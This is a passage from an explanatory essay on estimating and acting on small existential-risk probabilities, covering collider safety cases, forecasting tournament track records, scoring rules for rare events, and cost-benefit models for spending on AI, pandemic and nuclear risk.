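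Another objection is that the method could be used to forbid any action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the one-in-a-billion estimate at face value, the overall estimate is still about one in 10 million.

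### The particle colliders

Some critics feared that two particle colliders, the RHIC at Brookhaven in New York and the LHC at CERN near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. They feared that a collision would create a black hole or a clump of "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself.

Physicists answered the fear that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would create dangerous strange matter by pointing to cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. In 1999, Arnon Dar and colleagues used this argument to calculate that the chance of creating such matter was less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in the calculation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error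 would be about 0.3%. The risk from a flawed argument would then exceed the published bound unless the chance of disaster given an error was below about one in 1.5 million.

In 2005, five years after the RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. The argument ignored the anthropic shadow, which made the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. They corrected for this and found a risk of less than one in a trillion a year, lower than the original bound. The episode supports the claim that experts overlook flaws in safety arguments, although correcting this one did not reveal a large risk.

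For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. The world population was then 6.5 billion. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of destroying the Earth must be below $1{,}000 / 6.5 \text{ billion}$, or about 1.5 in 10 million. Suppose the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if it is flawed must then be below

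$$\frac{1.5 \times 10^{-7}}{10^{-4}} = 0.15\%$$

They thought that assuming such a low figure without further argument would be too bold, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final. They chose the numbers only as an illustration.

A figure well below 0.15% seems defensible here. If a safety argument fails, you go back to the credence you would have had without it. For a black hole to destroy the Earth, the collider would have to produce one that did not evaporate and then grew quickly, and each of these steps was speculative. But somebody has to make that judgement openly, and a report that gives only $P(X \mid A)$ leaves it out.

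In the LHC's 2008 safety analysis, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the collider would not be dangerous. They first argued that any black holes would evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have had noticeable effects. If they were both stable and uncharged, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments were independent and each had a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. These three share some physics, so the chance of them all failing is higher than that calculation implies.

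The Large Hadron Collider has been running at high energy since 2010 without causing a catastrophe. Those sixteen safe years barely help us judge whether the annual risk is one in a million or one in a billion, because they are almost equally likely in either case.

### Track records

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the forecasts on those questions with the outcomes.

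Superforecasters roughly matched the experts even on questions in the experts' own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The questions covered three tests of AI models (MATH for mathematics problems, MMLU for general knowledge and QuALITY for understanding long texts) and the date when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

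| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Bayes' theorem can help estimate how much this should count. If you started with equal confidence in the two groups' views of AI progress, the olympiad result alone would raise your credence in the experts' view to 8.6/(8.6 + 2.3), or about 79%. All four results depended on the rapid improvement of the same kind of model, so they are not independent. If they were, together they would raise your credence to more than 98%.

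*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a similar pattern in forecasts that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. Both superforecasters and AI experts underestimated progress on MATH and other tests. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

The superforecasters were closer on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. A single accuracy score therefore hides which group did better on which subject, and someone deciding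 whom to believe about AI should give more weight to the AI questions.

Better forecasts of AI progress are only indirect evidence about extinction. The AI experts and the superforecasters gave different estimates of extinction risk partly because they expected AI to progress at different speeds. The rest of the gap must come from other beliefs, such as whether people could keep control of AI systems, and none of the four resolved AI questions tested those beliefs.

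The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for a direct link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and not statistically significant, so neither optimists nor pessimists can use the tournament's results to claim that better forecasters agree with them. With only 38 questions, many of them related, the study could easily have missed a modest correlation, so it doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless over long periods.

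Simple formulas also did well. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no change will score well on catastrophes until the first one occurs, so a good record on these questions is weak evidence that a forecaster would recognise a real danger. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

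More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the experts would again have been more accurate about the speed of AI progress, but that would not test anyone's view of what happens afterwards.

### Whether scoring can detect exaggerated small risks

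A forecaster can have an excellent record on ordinary questions and still exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no scoring rule can adequately penalise this. They imagine two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The exact forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. The cautious forecaster does the same but never goes below 1%, so she reports 1% for a one-in-a-million event.

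Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave an event probability $q$ receives $\ln q$ if it happens and $\ln(1-q)$ if it does not. Higher scores are better. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the exact forecaster would need to answer about 100 million questions to have a 95% chance of outscoring the cautious one. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, the exact forecaster would need about a trillion. They conclude that nobody could detect the cautious forecaster's exaggeration in practice.

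The example specifies that the two people forecast "two different sets of events", and this assumption is responsible for most of the result. When the questions differ, either forecaster may get easier ones or luckier outcomes, and these chance differences are far larger than the effect of the 1% floor. If $e$ is the floor, the exact forecaster's average advantage is roughly proportional to $e^2$, so the number of questions needed grows as $1/e^4$. When $e$ is 0.01, this gives a rough figure of 100 million, leaving out constants. Including them raises it to about $21.6/e^4$, or 2 billion.

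If both people answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts for every event above 1% and receive identical scores. Only the events below 1% can separate them. For one of those, with true probability $p$, the exact forecaster's expected advantage is

$$p \ln\frac{p}{e} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-e}$$

Averaged over all questions, this is approximately $e^2/4$. The variance of the difference between their scores is also approximately $e^2/4$ per question. For a 95% chance of winning, the expected advantage over $N$ questions must be about 1.645 times its standard deviation, so

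$$N \approx 1.645^2 \times \frac{e^2/4}{(e^2/4)^2} \approx \frac{10.8}{e^2}$$

A floor of 1% reduces the number of questions needed from 100 million to roughly 100,000. The Brier score needs about $8.1/e^2$ questions, which is roughly 80,000 instead of a trillion.

Even this is wasteful, because 99% of the questions concern events above the floor and don't help tell the two forecasters apart. If every question is about an event below 1%, the number of questions needed falls to about $10.8/e$, or roughly 1,000. The organiser can choose such questions without knowing the true probabilities, by picking the ones on which the two forecasters disagree.

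These figures are approximate. Only about five of 1,000 such events would happen, and the result depends heavily on those five. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues warn in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) that the normal distribution, used in the calculation above, is a poor guide for probabilities near zero. Replacing it with exact counts lowers the chance of the right person winning from 95% to about 93%. Showing a statistically significant difference, and not merely a higher score, would require four or five times as many questions.

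The earthquake work also shows how often a test can be inconclusive. Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 combinations of place, time and magnitude. One forecaster gave each a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and another gave a third of that. Their test favours the first forecaster if more than 12 earthquakes happen and the second if fewer than two do. Otherwise it is inconclusive. If the first forecaster is right, the expected number of earthquakes is 10, and the chance of more than 12 is only about 21%.

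### Which errors a short record favours

Narayanan and Kapoor think scoring encourages people to exaggerate. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range. But they acknowledge in a note that the best report is the mean of the range. Suppose you are 90% confident that a risk is one in a million and 10% confident that it is 5%. The mean is about 0.5%, thousands of times the figure you think most likely. You would be reporting your credence without exaggeration if you said 0.5%, which is high for the same reason that a one in a billion estimate rises when you allow for a possible flaw in the argument behind it.

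With few questions, a forecaster who gives 0.1% to events that really have a 1% chance will usually, by luck, outscore one who correctly says 1%. Even with 50 such events, there is a 61% chance that none happens and the first forecaster scores better. A single event would reverse the result, because under the logarithmic score it would cancel the advantage gained from about 250 non-events.

Coelho (2026) proves a related result in *Comparing tail forecasts* for forecasts that give a range, such as one meant to contain 99% of outcomes. The effective sample size is the number of outcomes outside the range, however many days the data cover. When that number is very small, a standard statistical test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, regardless of which forecaster is better. A complacent forecaster's record on rare events can therefore look good for a long time.

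The choice of scoring rule also affects how forecasts of rare events are judged. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) compares giving 0.01% to an event with a 1% chance and giving 40% to an event with a 41% chance. The logarithmic score penalises the first error more than 100 times as heavily as the second, while the Brier score penalises them almost equally. If the true probability is 0.1%, the Brier score even favours a forecast of 0% over one of 0.3%. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may suit warning systems better, because false certainty can lead to deaths.

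People can detect exaggerated small probabilities in a large sample of market prices. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied more than 300,000 prices on Kalshi, a US prediction market where prices cannot go below 1 cent. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, because the events happened much less often than the prices implied. This is a bias in the market as a whole, and identifying one trader who exaggerates would require a long list of that person's forecasts.

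AI systems could answer 1,000 questions about unlikely events, which few people would have the patience to do. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on its benchmark. A test with only low-probability questions could show whether a system tends to give 1% when it should give 0.1%.

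Much smaller probabilities remain impractical to test, because rejecting a forecast of one in 10,000 as too high would take about 30,000 independent questions on which the event did not happen. Forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of deaths in the next pandemic, are also hard to check at the extremes. According to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), proper scoring rules, which reward people for reporting what they believe, cannot reliably distinguish forecasts by how they treat the most extreme values.

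A forecaster could also pass a test on rare strikes, storms and resignations and still be wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to a good election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. A good record on elections is little reason to believe the forecast about aliens. This objection holds even though their estimate of 100 million questions is wrong.

### Whether governments should use AI extinction estimates

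Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. In their view, a probability estimate could be justified by a record of similar events, a reliable theory, or a forecaster's success at similar predictions. Estimates of asteroid risk are based on a record of smaller impacts and a physical theory, but they argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI have none of these three justifications.

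Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual comparisons, such as the extinction of other animals or the industrial revolution, because these reveal little about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Models of how much computing power AI needs do not address loss of control. Forecasters are therefore left to rely on intuition, and their answers vary enormously. In the XPT, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at 0.12% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that worried people are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, which would inflate the estimates.

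Forecasting can be useful even without a perfect reference class. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a reply written while Hickman was working at the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The platform's users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before it happened. News articles at the time carried confident predictions that Russia would not invade. But one success is weak evidence, and forecasters have many past invasions to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the example and still say that extinction caused by AI is much less like any recorded event.

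The more serious reply is that declining to act also depends on a judgement of risk. Commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander pointed out that uncertainty also weakens the case against acting. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know whether a restriction would raise or lower it. Hickman likewise observes that calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, though a vaguer one.

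A simple calculation shows how the judgement enters. Suppose a law costs $20 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that society values at $100 trillion. The law breaks even when the probability of the catastrophe is

$$\frac{\$20 \text{ billion}}{0.1 \times \$100 \text{ trillion}} = 0.2\%$$

Even if nobody mentions a number in the debate, a government that rejects the law because it costs more than it is worth is assuming that the risk is lower than 0.2%, or doubting that the law would remove a tenth of it.

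Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to limit freedom, much as a criminal court places it on the prosecution. Under this rule, a government could decline to restrict AI without deciding that it is safe, just as a court can acquit somebody without deciding that they are innocent. The rule is coherent and explains why they scrutinise high estimates more closely than low ones. But courts accept some wrongful acquittals because they consider wrongful convictions worse. If wrongly declining to restrict AI could lead to human extinction, whether to keep the same burden of proof depends partly on how likely that outcome is.

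Numerical estimates also help people find errors in each other's reasoning that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. Hickman imagines somebody who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise that estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a present risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times what the person claims.

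Demanding strong evidence before any action can also prevent people from collecting it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the evidence on AI comes largely from companies that can choose what to publish, and favours harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986 contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. The paper recommends that governments begin with rules that help people identify and study the risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also takes evidence-based policy to include predictions based on technical methods and historical experience, as well as observed harms.

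Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they support forecasts of nearer, more measurable things, such as AI's effects on jobs. Englander would add that a policy should also help if the risk is high. A requirement to report serious AI accidents could meet both conditions, since the reports would be useful at almost any level of risk. A ban on training more powerful models would have large and certain drawbacks, so it could not meet both conditions, and the case for it depends much more on how high the risk is. An unexplained survey median is a poor basis for that decision.

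## Comparing interventions with uncertain probabilities

Spending on the largest risk is not always the best use of money. Suppose one programme costs $1 billion and removes a thousandth of a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, while another costs $100 million and halves a 0.1% risk. The absolute risk reduction, the number of percentage points by which a programme lowers the probability of catastrophe, equals the initial probability $p$ multiplied by the fraction $f$ that the programme removes.

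| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 0.1% |
| Fraction removed | 1/1,000 | 1/2 |
| Absolute risk reduction | 0.01 points | 0.05 points |
| Cost | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Reduction per $1 billion | 0.01 points | 0.5 points |

The cheaper programme is 50 times better per dollar, although the risk it addresses is 100 times smaller. It can't sustain that rate for long, because no amount of money can reduce a 0.1% risk by 0.5 percentage points. A funder with $1.1 billion should pay for the cheaper programme first and then consider the other.

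Programmes can also reduce each other's value. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and a system for detecting new pathogens in wastewater would halve the second. Either one alone would reduce the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would reduce it by only a further 0.25.

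### When a ranking of risks is enough

A ranking of risks is enough to choose between two programmes if the one against the larger risk costs no more and removes at least as large a fraction of its risk. This might be true of two vaccines that cost about the same and work about equally well against different diseases.

The size of a risk limits how much any programme against it can achieve. If the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid this century is one in a million, a perfect defence against asteroids would reduce existential risk by no more than removing 1/100,000 of a 10% risk would.

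A funder who has probability intervals can start by comparing the worst case for one programme with the best case for the other. If both probabilities in the table could be three times too high or too low, the 10% risk might be 30% and the 0.1% risk might be 0.033%. Even then, the cheaper programme would be more than five times better per dollar, so the funder can choose it without resolving the uncertainty.

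People usually know less about the fractions than about the probabilities. If the expensive programme also removed ten times as much as expected, and the cheaper one only a tenth as much, the expensive programme would be 18 times better, but this would take four large errors in its favour. If the errors are independent, follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, and are each that bad only 5% of the time, the cheaper programme is still better in about 96% of cases. Errors that multiply both risks by the same factor don't affect the comparison, so a question format that doubles everybody's estimates leaves the ratio at 50.

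The programme that is probably better can still have the lower expected reduction in risk. If the expensive programme had a 10% chance of a breakthrough that halved the 10% risk, its expected reduction would rise by 0.5 percentage points. The two programmes would then be about equal per dollar, even though the expensive one would do worse nine times out of ten.

### Ord's table

In *The Precipice*, Ord published a table of his credences that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years.

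| Hazard | Probability |
|---|---|
| Exploding star | 1 in 1 billion |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other dangers caused by people | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers caused by people | 1 in 30 |
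| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All hazards | 1 in 6 |

Ord warned readers of *The Precipice* not to treat its risk estimates as objective or precise. He wanted to show the right order of magnitude, and thought each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The estimates also take into account future efforts to prevent these catastrophes. In a 2024 talk, he said that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen.

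If each of Ord's figures were off by up to a factor of three, AI would still be at least 11 times as dangerous as nuclear war. But engineered pandemics could rank above AI, because their risk could be as high as 10% and the risk from AI as low as 3.3%. Other people's estimates also differ from Ord's by far more than a factor of three. The median superforecaster's estimate for engineered pathogens in the XPT was about 330 times lower, although Ord's definition is broader.

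Funders could not set a budget from even a perfectly accurate table of probabilities, because they also need to know how much their spending would reduce each risk. Ord gives unforeseen dangers the same 1 in 30 as engineered pandemics, but a funder can pay for vaccines and safer laboratories, and it is much less clear what would reduce an unforeseen danger. The AI figure is a little more helpful because Ord explained how he reached it. He estimated a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does, then multiplied the two. Safety research could lower the 20%, and a ban on building such systems could lower the 50%.

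### Whether a precise p(doom) matters

Some people who work on AI risk think a precise p(doom) hardly matters for strategy. At 1%, the risk from AI would already be ten times Ord's estimate for either nuclear war or climate change, and a funder would support much the same safety research at 1% as at 90%. On this view, it is more useful to estimate how far each project can lower the risk. The economist Charles Jones similarly told Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches, that even a 1% probability justifies economically large action.

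This works well for safety research, where the main cost is money, but badly for actions that could do great harm if the risk turned out to be low, such as delaying a useful technology.

Suppose superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would either kill everyone, with probability $p$, or end death from disease and old age. About 0.75% of people die each year, so about 7% of the people alive today would die during a ten-year delay. If the delay removed the whole risk, the other 93% would survive, compared with an expected share of $1-p$ without a delay. The delay would therefore save lives if $p$ were 10%, but lead to more deaths if $p$ were 5%. AI Impacts' median for AI researchers moved from one of these values to the other between 2023 and 2024. If the delay removed only half of the risk, it would save lives only if $p$ were above about 13.5%.

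Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also considers only people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and his models often favour accepting even a high probability of catastrophe. If people have 40 years left on average and survivors would live for 1,400, launching superintelligence raises average lifespan as long as

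$$p < 1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which most people would find monstrous. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's support for moving quickly abhorrent in present circumstances.

Counting future generations changes the answer. If humanity could last a million years, a ten-year delay takes up only 1/100,000 of that time, so it would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk of extinction by just a tenth of a percentage point. Somebody who takes this view can support a delay without a precise p(doom), while somebody who counts only existing people may need to know it to within a few percentage points. The question has practical importance because the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence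 to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Precision also matters when an action lowers one risk and raises another. A company might skip safety tests to stay ahead of a less careful rival. Suppose this raises the company's own accident risk from 6% to 8% and halves the risk that the rival causes a catastrophe. Skipping the tests lowers the total risk only if the rival's risk was above 4%. People who agree that both risks are "well above 1%" could still disagree about whether the company should skip them.

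### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley estimate what the US government should pay to prevent catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They start with Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the combined risk is

$$1 - 0.90 \times 0.97 \times 0.95 \approx 17\%$$

or about 1.85% per decade. They then propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring and AI safety research. They judge that these would lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

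A reduction in the risk of death can be priced using the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

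The calculation has three steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
2. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years gives $1.27 trillion / $1.07^{10}$, or $646 billion.

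The measures therefore pass the test at a cost of $400 billion. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the case doesn't depend on placing a high value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs, and they think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

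Suppose the probabilities are ten times too high, so that the risk is 0.185% per decade. The $646 billion benefit is calculated from the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, not directly from the 1.85%, but that reduction is 5.4% of the original risk. If the measures still remove 5.4%, the reduction falls to 0.01 points and the benefit to about $65 billion, far below the cost. On the less cautious inputs, the benefit falls to about $800 billion, still twice the cost. To keep the 0.1-point reduction, the measures would have to remove more than half of the smaller risk. Whether the programme would still be worth its cost after a tenfold error therefore depends on how much of the risk it removes, and Shulman and Thornley give little evidence for that.

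The pandemic measures have a better defence. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth about $32 billion a year, more than the proposed measures would cost. A government could accept this argument even if it thought a pandemic could not cause human extinction.

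A forum post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies the method to forecasts by the XPT's superforecasters, who put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 3.85%. Reducing that risk by a hundredth would save about 14,000 expected American lives, worth up to $44 billion to the US government at $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

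The post's figures for individual hazards show how a severity threshold can distort a comparison. Removing a hundredth of the catastrophic risk by 2100 appears to be worth $11 billion for nuclear war and $5.9 billion for AI. For extinction risk alone, the values are $2 billion for nuclear war and $10.5 billion for AI. The two AI values are inconsistent, because every extinction is also a catastrophe and preventing AI catastrophes cannot be worth less than preventing the extinctions among them. The inconsistency arises because the calculation for catastrophic risk assumes that a catastrophe kills only 10% of people. If extinctions kill everyone and other catastrophes kill 10%, the expected deaths are about 0.56% of humanity for AI and 0.47% for nuclear war, so the same proportional reduction in risk is worth more for AI.

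### A budget for AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of national income a country should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. His model has a single such risk about ten years ahead, with a benchmark probability of 1%. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade.

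The best share to spend depends heavily on the probability. It is 23.2% if the risk is 2%, 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and zero if the risk is 0.1%. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar yields about $3 of benefit at a risk of 1%, but only 30 cents at 0.1%. A tenfold error in the probability can therefore decide whether to spend anything, so knowing that the risk is above a low threshold is not always enough. If spending removed a larger share of the risk, some could be justified even at 0.1%.

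Jones also ran the model 10 million times, drawing the risk from 0 to 2% and varying how much of it people could remove, how well spending worked, the value of a life and the time available. The best share of income to spend on reducing the risk was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%, with an average of 8.1%. When he let the risk go up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best share was zero in only 13% of runs.

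The 8.1% figure is an average of the best spending level in each run, calculated as though the government knew that run's values. A real government has to choose one budget before it knows which values are right, so the average is not itself a recommended budget. To find the best single budget, Jones would need to test each candidate budget across all the runs and select the one with the highest average benefit.

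### How pessimism can lower the value of prevention

Jones's main results, like most of the benefit that Shulman and Thornley count, concern people who are already alive. Many philosophers think the main reason to prevent extinction is the much larger number of people who could live later. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) uses a model from Ord to argue that, on this view, a higher risk makes prevention less valuable, though the reverse may seem natural.

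Suppose each century of human existence has value $v$, each century has the same risk $r$ of extinction, and nothing has value after extinction. If humanity gets the value of a century only by surviving it, the expected value of the future is

$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \cdots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

With a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

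Now suppose a programme removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by $fr$. Survival brings the value of this century plus the expected value of the future after it:

$$v + V = v + \frac{v(1-r)}{r} = \frac{v}{r}$$

The programme is therefore worth

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The risk $r$ cancels out, because a higher risk gives the programme more to remove but also shortens the future that the programme protects. Halving the risk is worth 50 years of human existence whether the risk is 20% or 2%. If a programme instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, a higher risk makes it less valuable. Removing one percentage point is worth 5 years when the risk is 20% and 50 years when it is 2%.

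This doesn't change the choice between the two programmes at the start of the section. Total risk from all causes is the same for both, so $v/r$ is too, and the funder should still choose the one that reduces risk more per dollar. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that preventing existential catastrophe is astronomically more valuable than other good work, such as reducing poverty. In this model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one century.

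Reducing existential risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable, but the increase is smaller for people who think the risk is high. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 50 times as much as the present century when the risk per century, $r$, is 0.2%, but only half as much as the present century when $r$ is 20%. If every century is equally valuable, removing a tenth of the risk in every future century is worth 5/9 of a century when $r$ is 20%.

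### If the danger is temporary

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay the same. Carl Sagan and others have suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which it has dangerous technology but has not yet learned to control it. If humanity survives this period, the risk may fall sharply and stay low.

Suppose the danger lasts for $N$ centuries at a risk of $r$ each, after which the risk falls to $s$. Nearly all the value of removing a fraction $f$ of this century's risk then comes from the better chance of reaching the safe period, and equals approximately

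$$f \, r \, (1-r)^{N-1} \times \frac{v(1-s)}{s}$$

Thorstad gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when $r$ is 20%, measured in centuries like the present one:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value can be very large, but only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. With 50 dangerous centuries, humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety. When the dangerous period is short, a higher risk also makes prevention more urgent, as intuition suggests. If the danger lasts two centuries, raising $r$ from 2% to 20% makes the same fractional cut in risk about eight times as valuable. In general, the value rises with $r$ until $r$ reaches $1/N$, then falls.

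Thorstad doubts that the risk will drop so far. If new technology causes the danger, later technology could be more dangerous still. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united, but India and China each have more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either government has now. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety and drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption causes the danger in this model, while most of the feared risks come from technology, and that the model assumes societies will spend the best possible amount on safety. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period.

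But reducing risk can have high expected value even if a funder doubts that the danger is temporary. Suppose you give a 90% chance to a constant risk of 20% per century and a 10% chance to the risk falling from 20% to 0.01% per century after two centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk adds 0.1 centuries of expected survival in the first case and 160 in the second, for an average of about 16. Thorstad could answer that this result depends almost entirely on a 10% credence with little evidence behind it. A constant 20% risk is also a strong claim, though, because it implies a chance of about 1 in 5 billion that humanity survives another 10,000 years.

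*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, adds that a constant risk might be much lower than people assume. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's rate of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at 0.1%, and 10,000 at 0.01%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect humanity to last 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.018% a year. This is much closer to Ng's rate than to Stern's.

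### Asking about interventions directly

All these calculations require an estimate of how much an intervention would change the risk, but researchers usually ask survey respondents only how large the risk is. They can instead ask the same people for one forecast with the intervention and one without it, assuming everything else stays the same.

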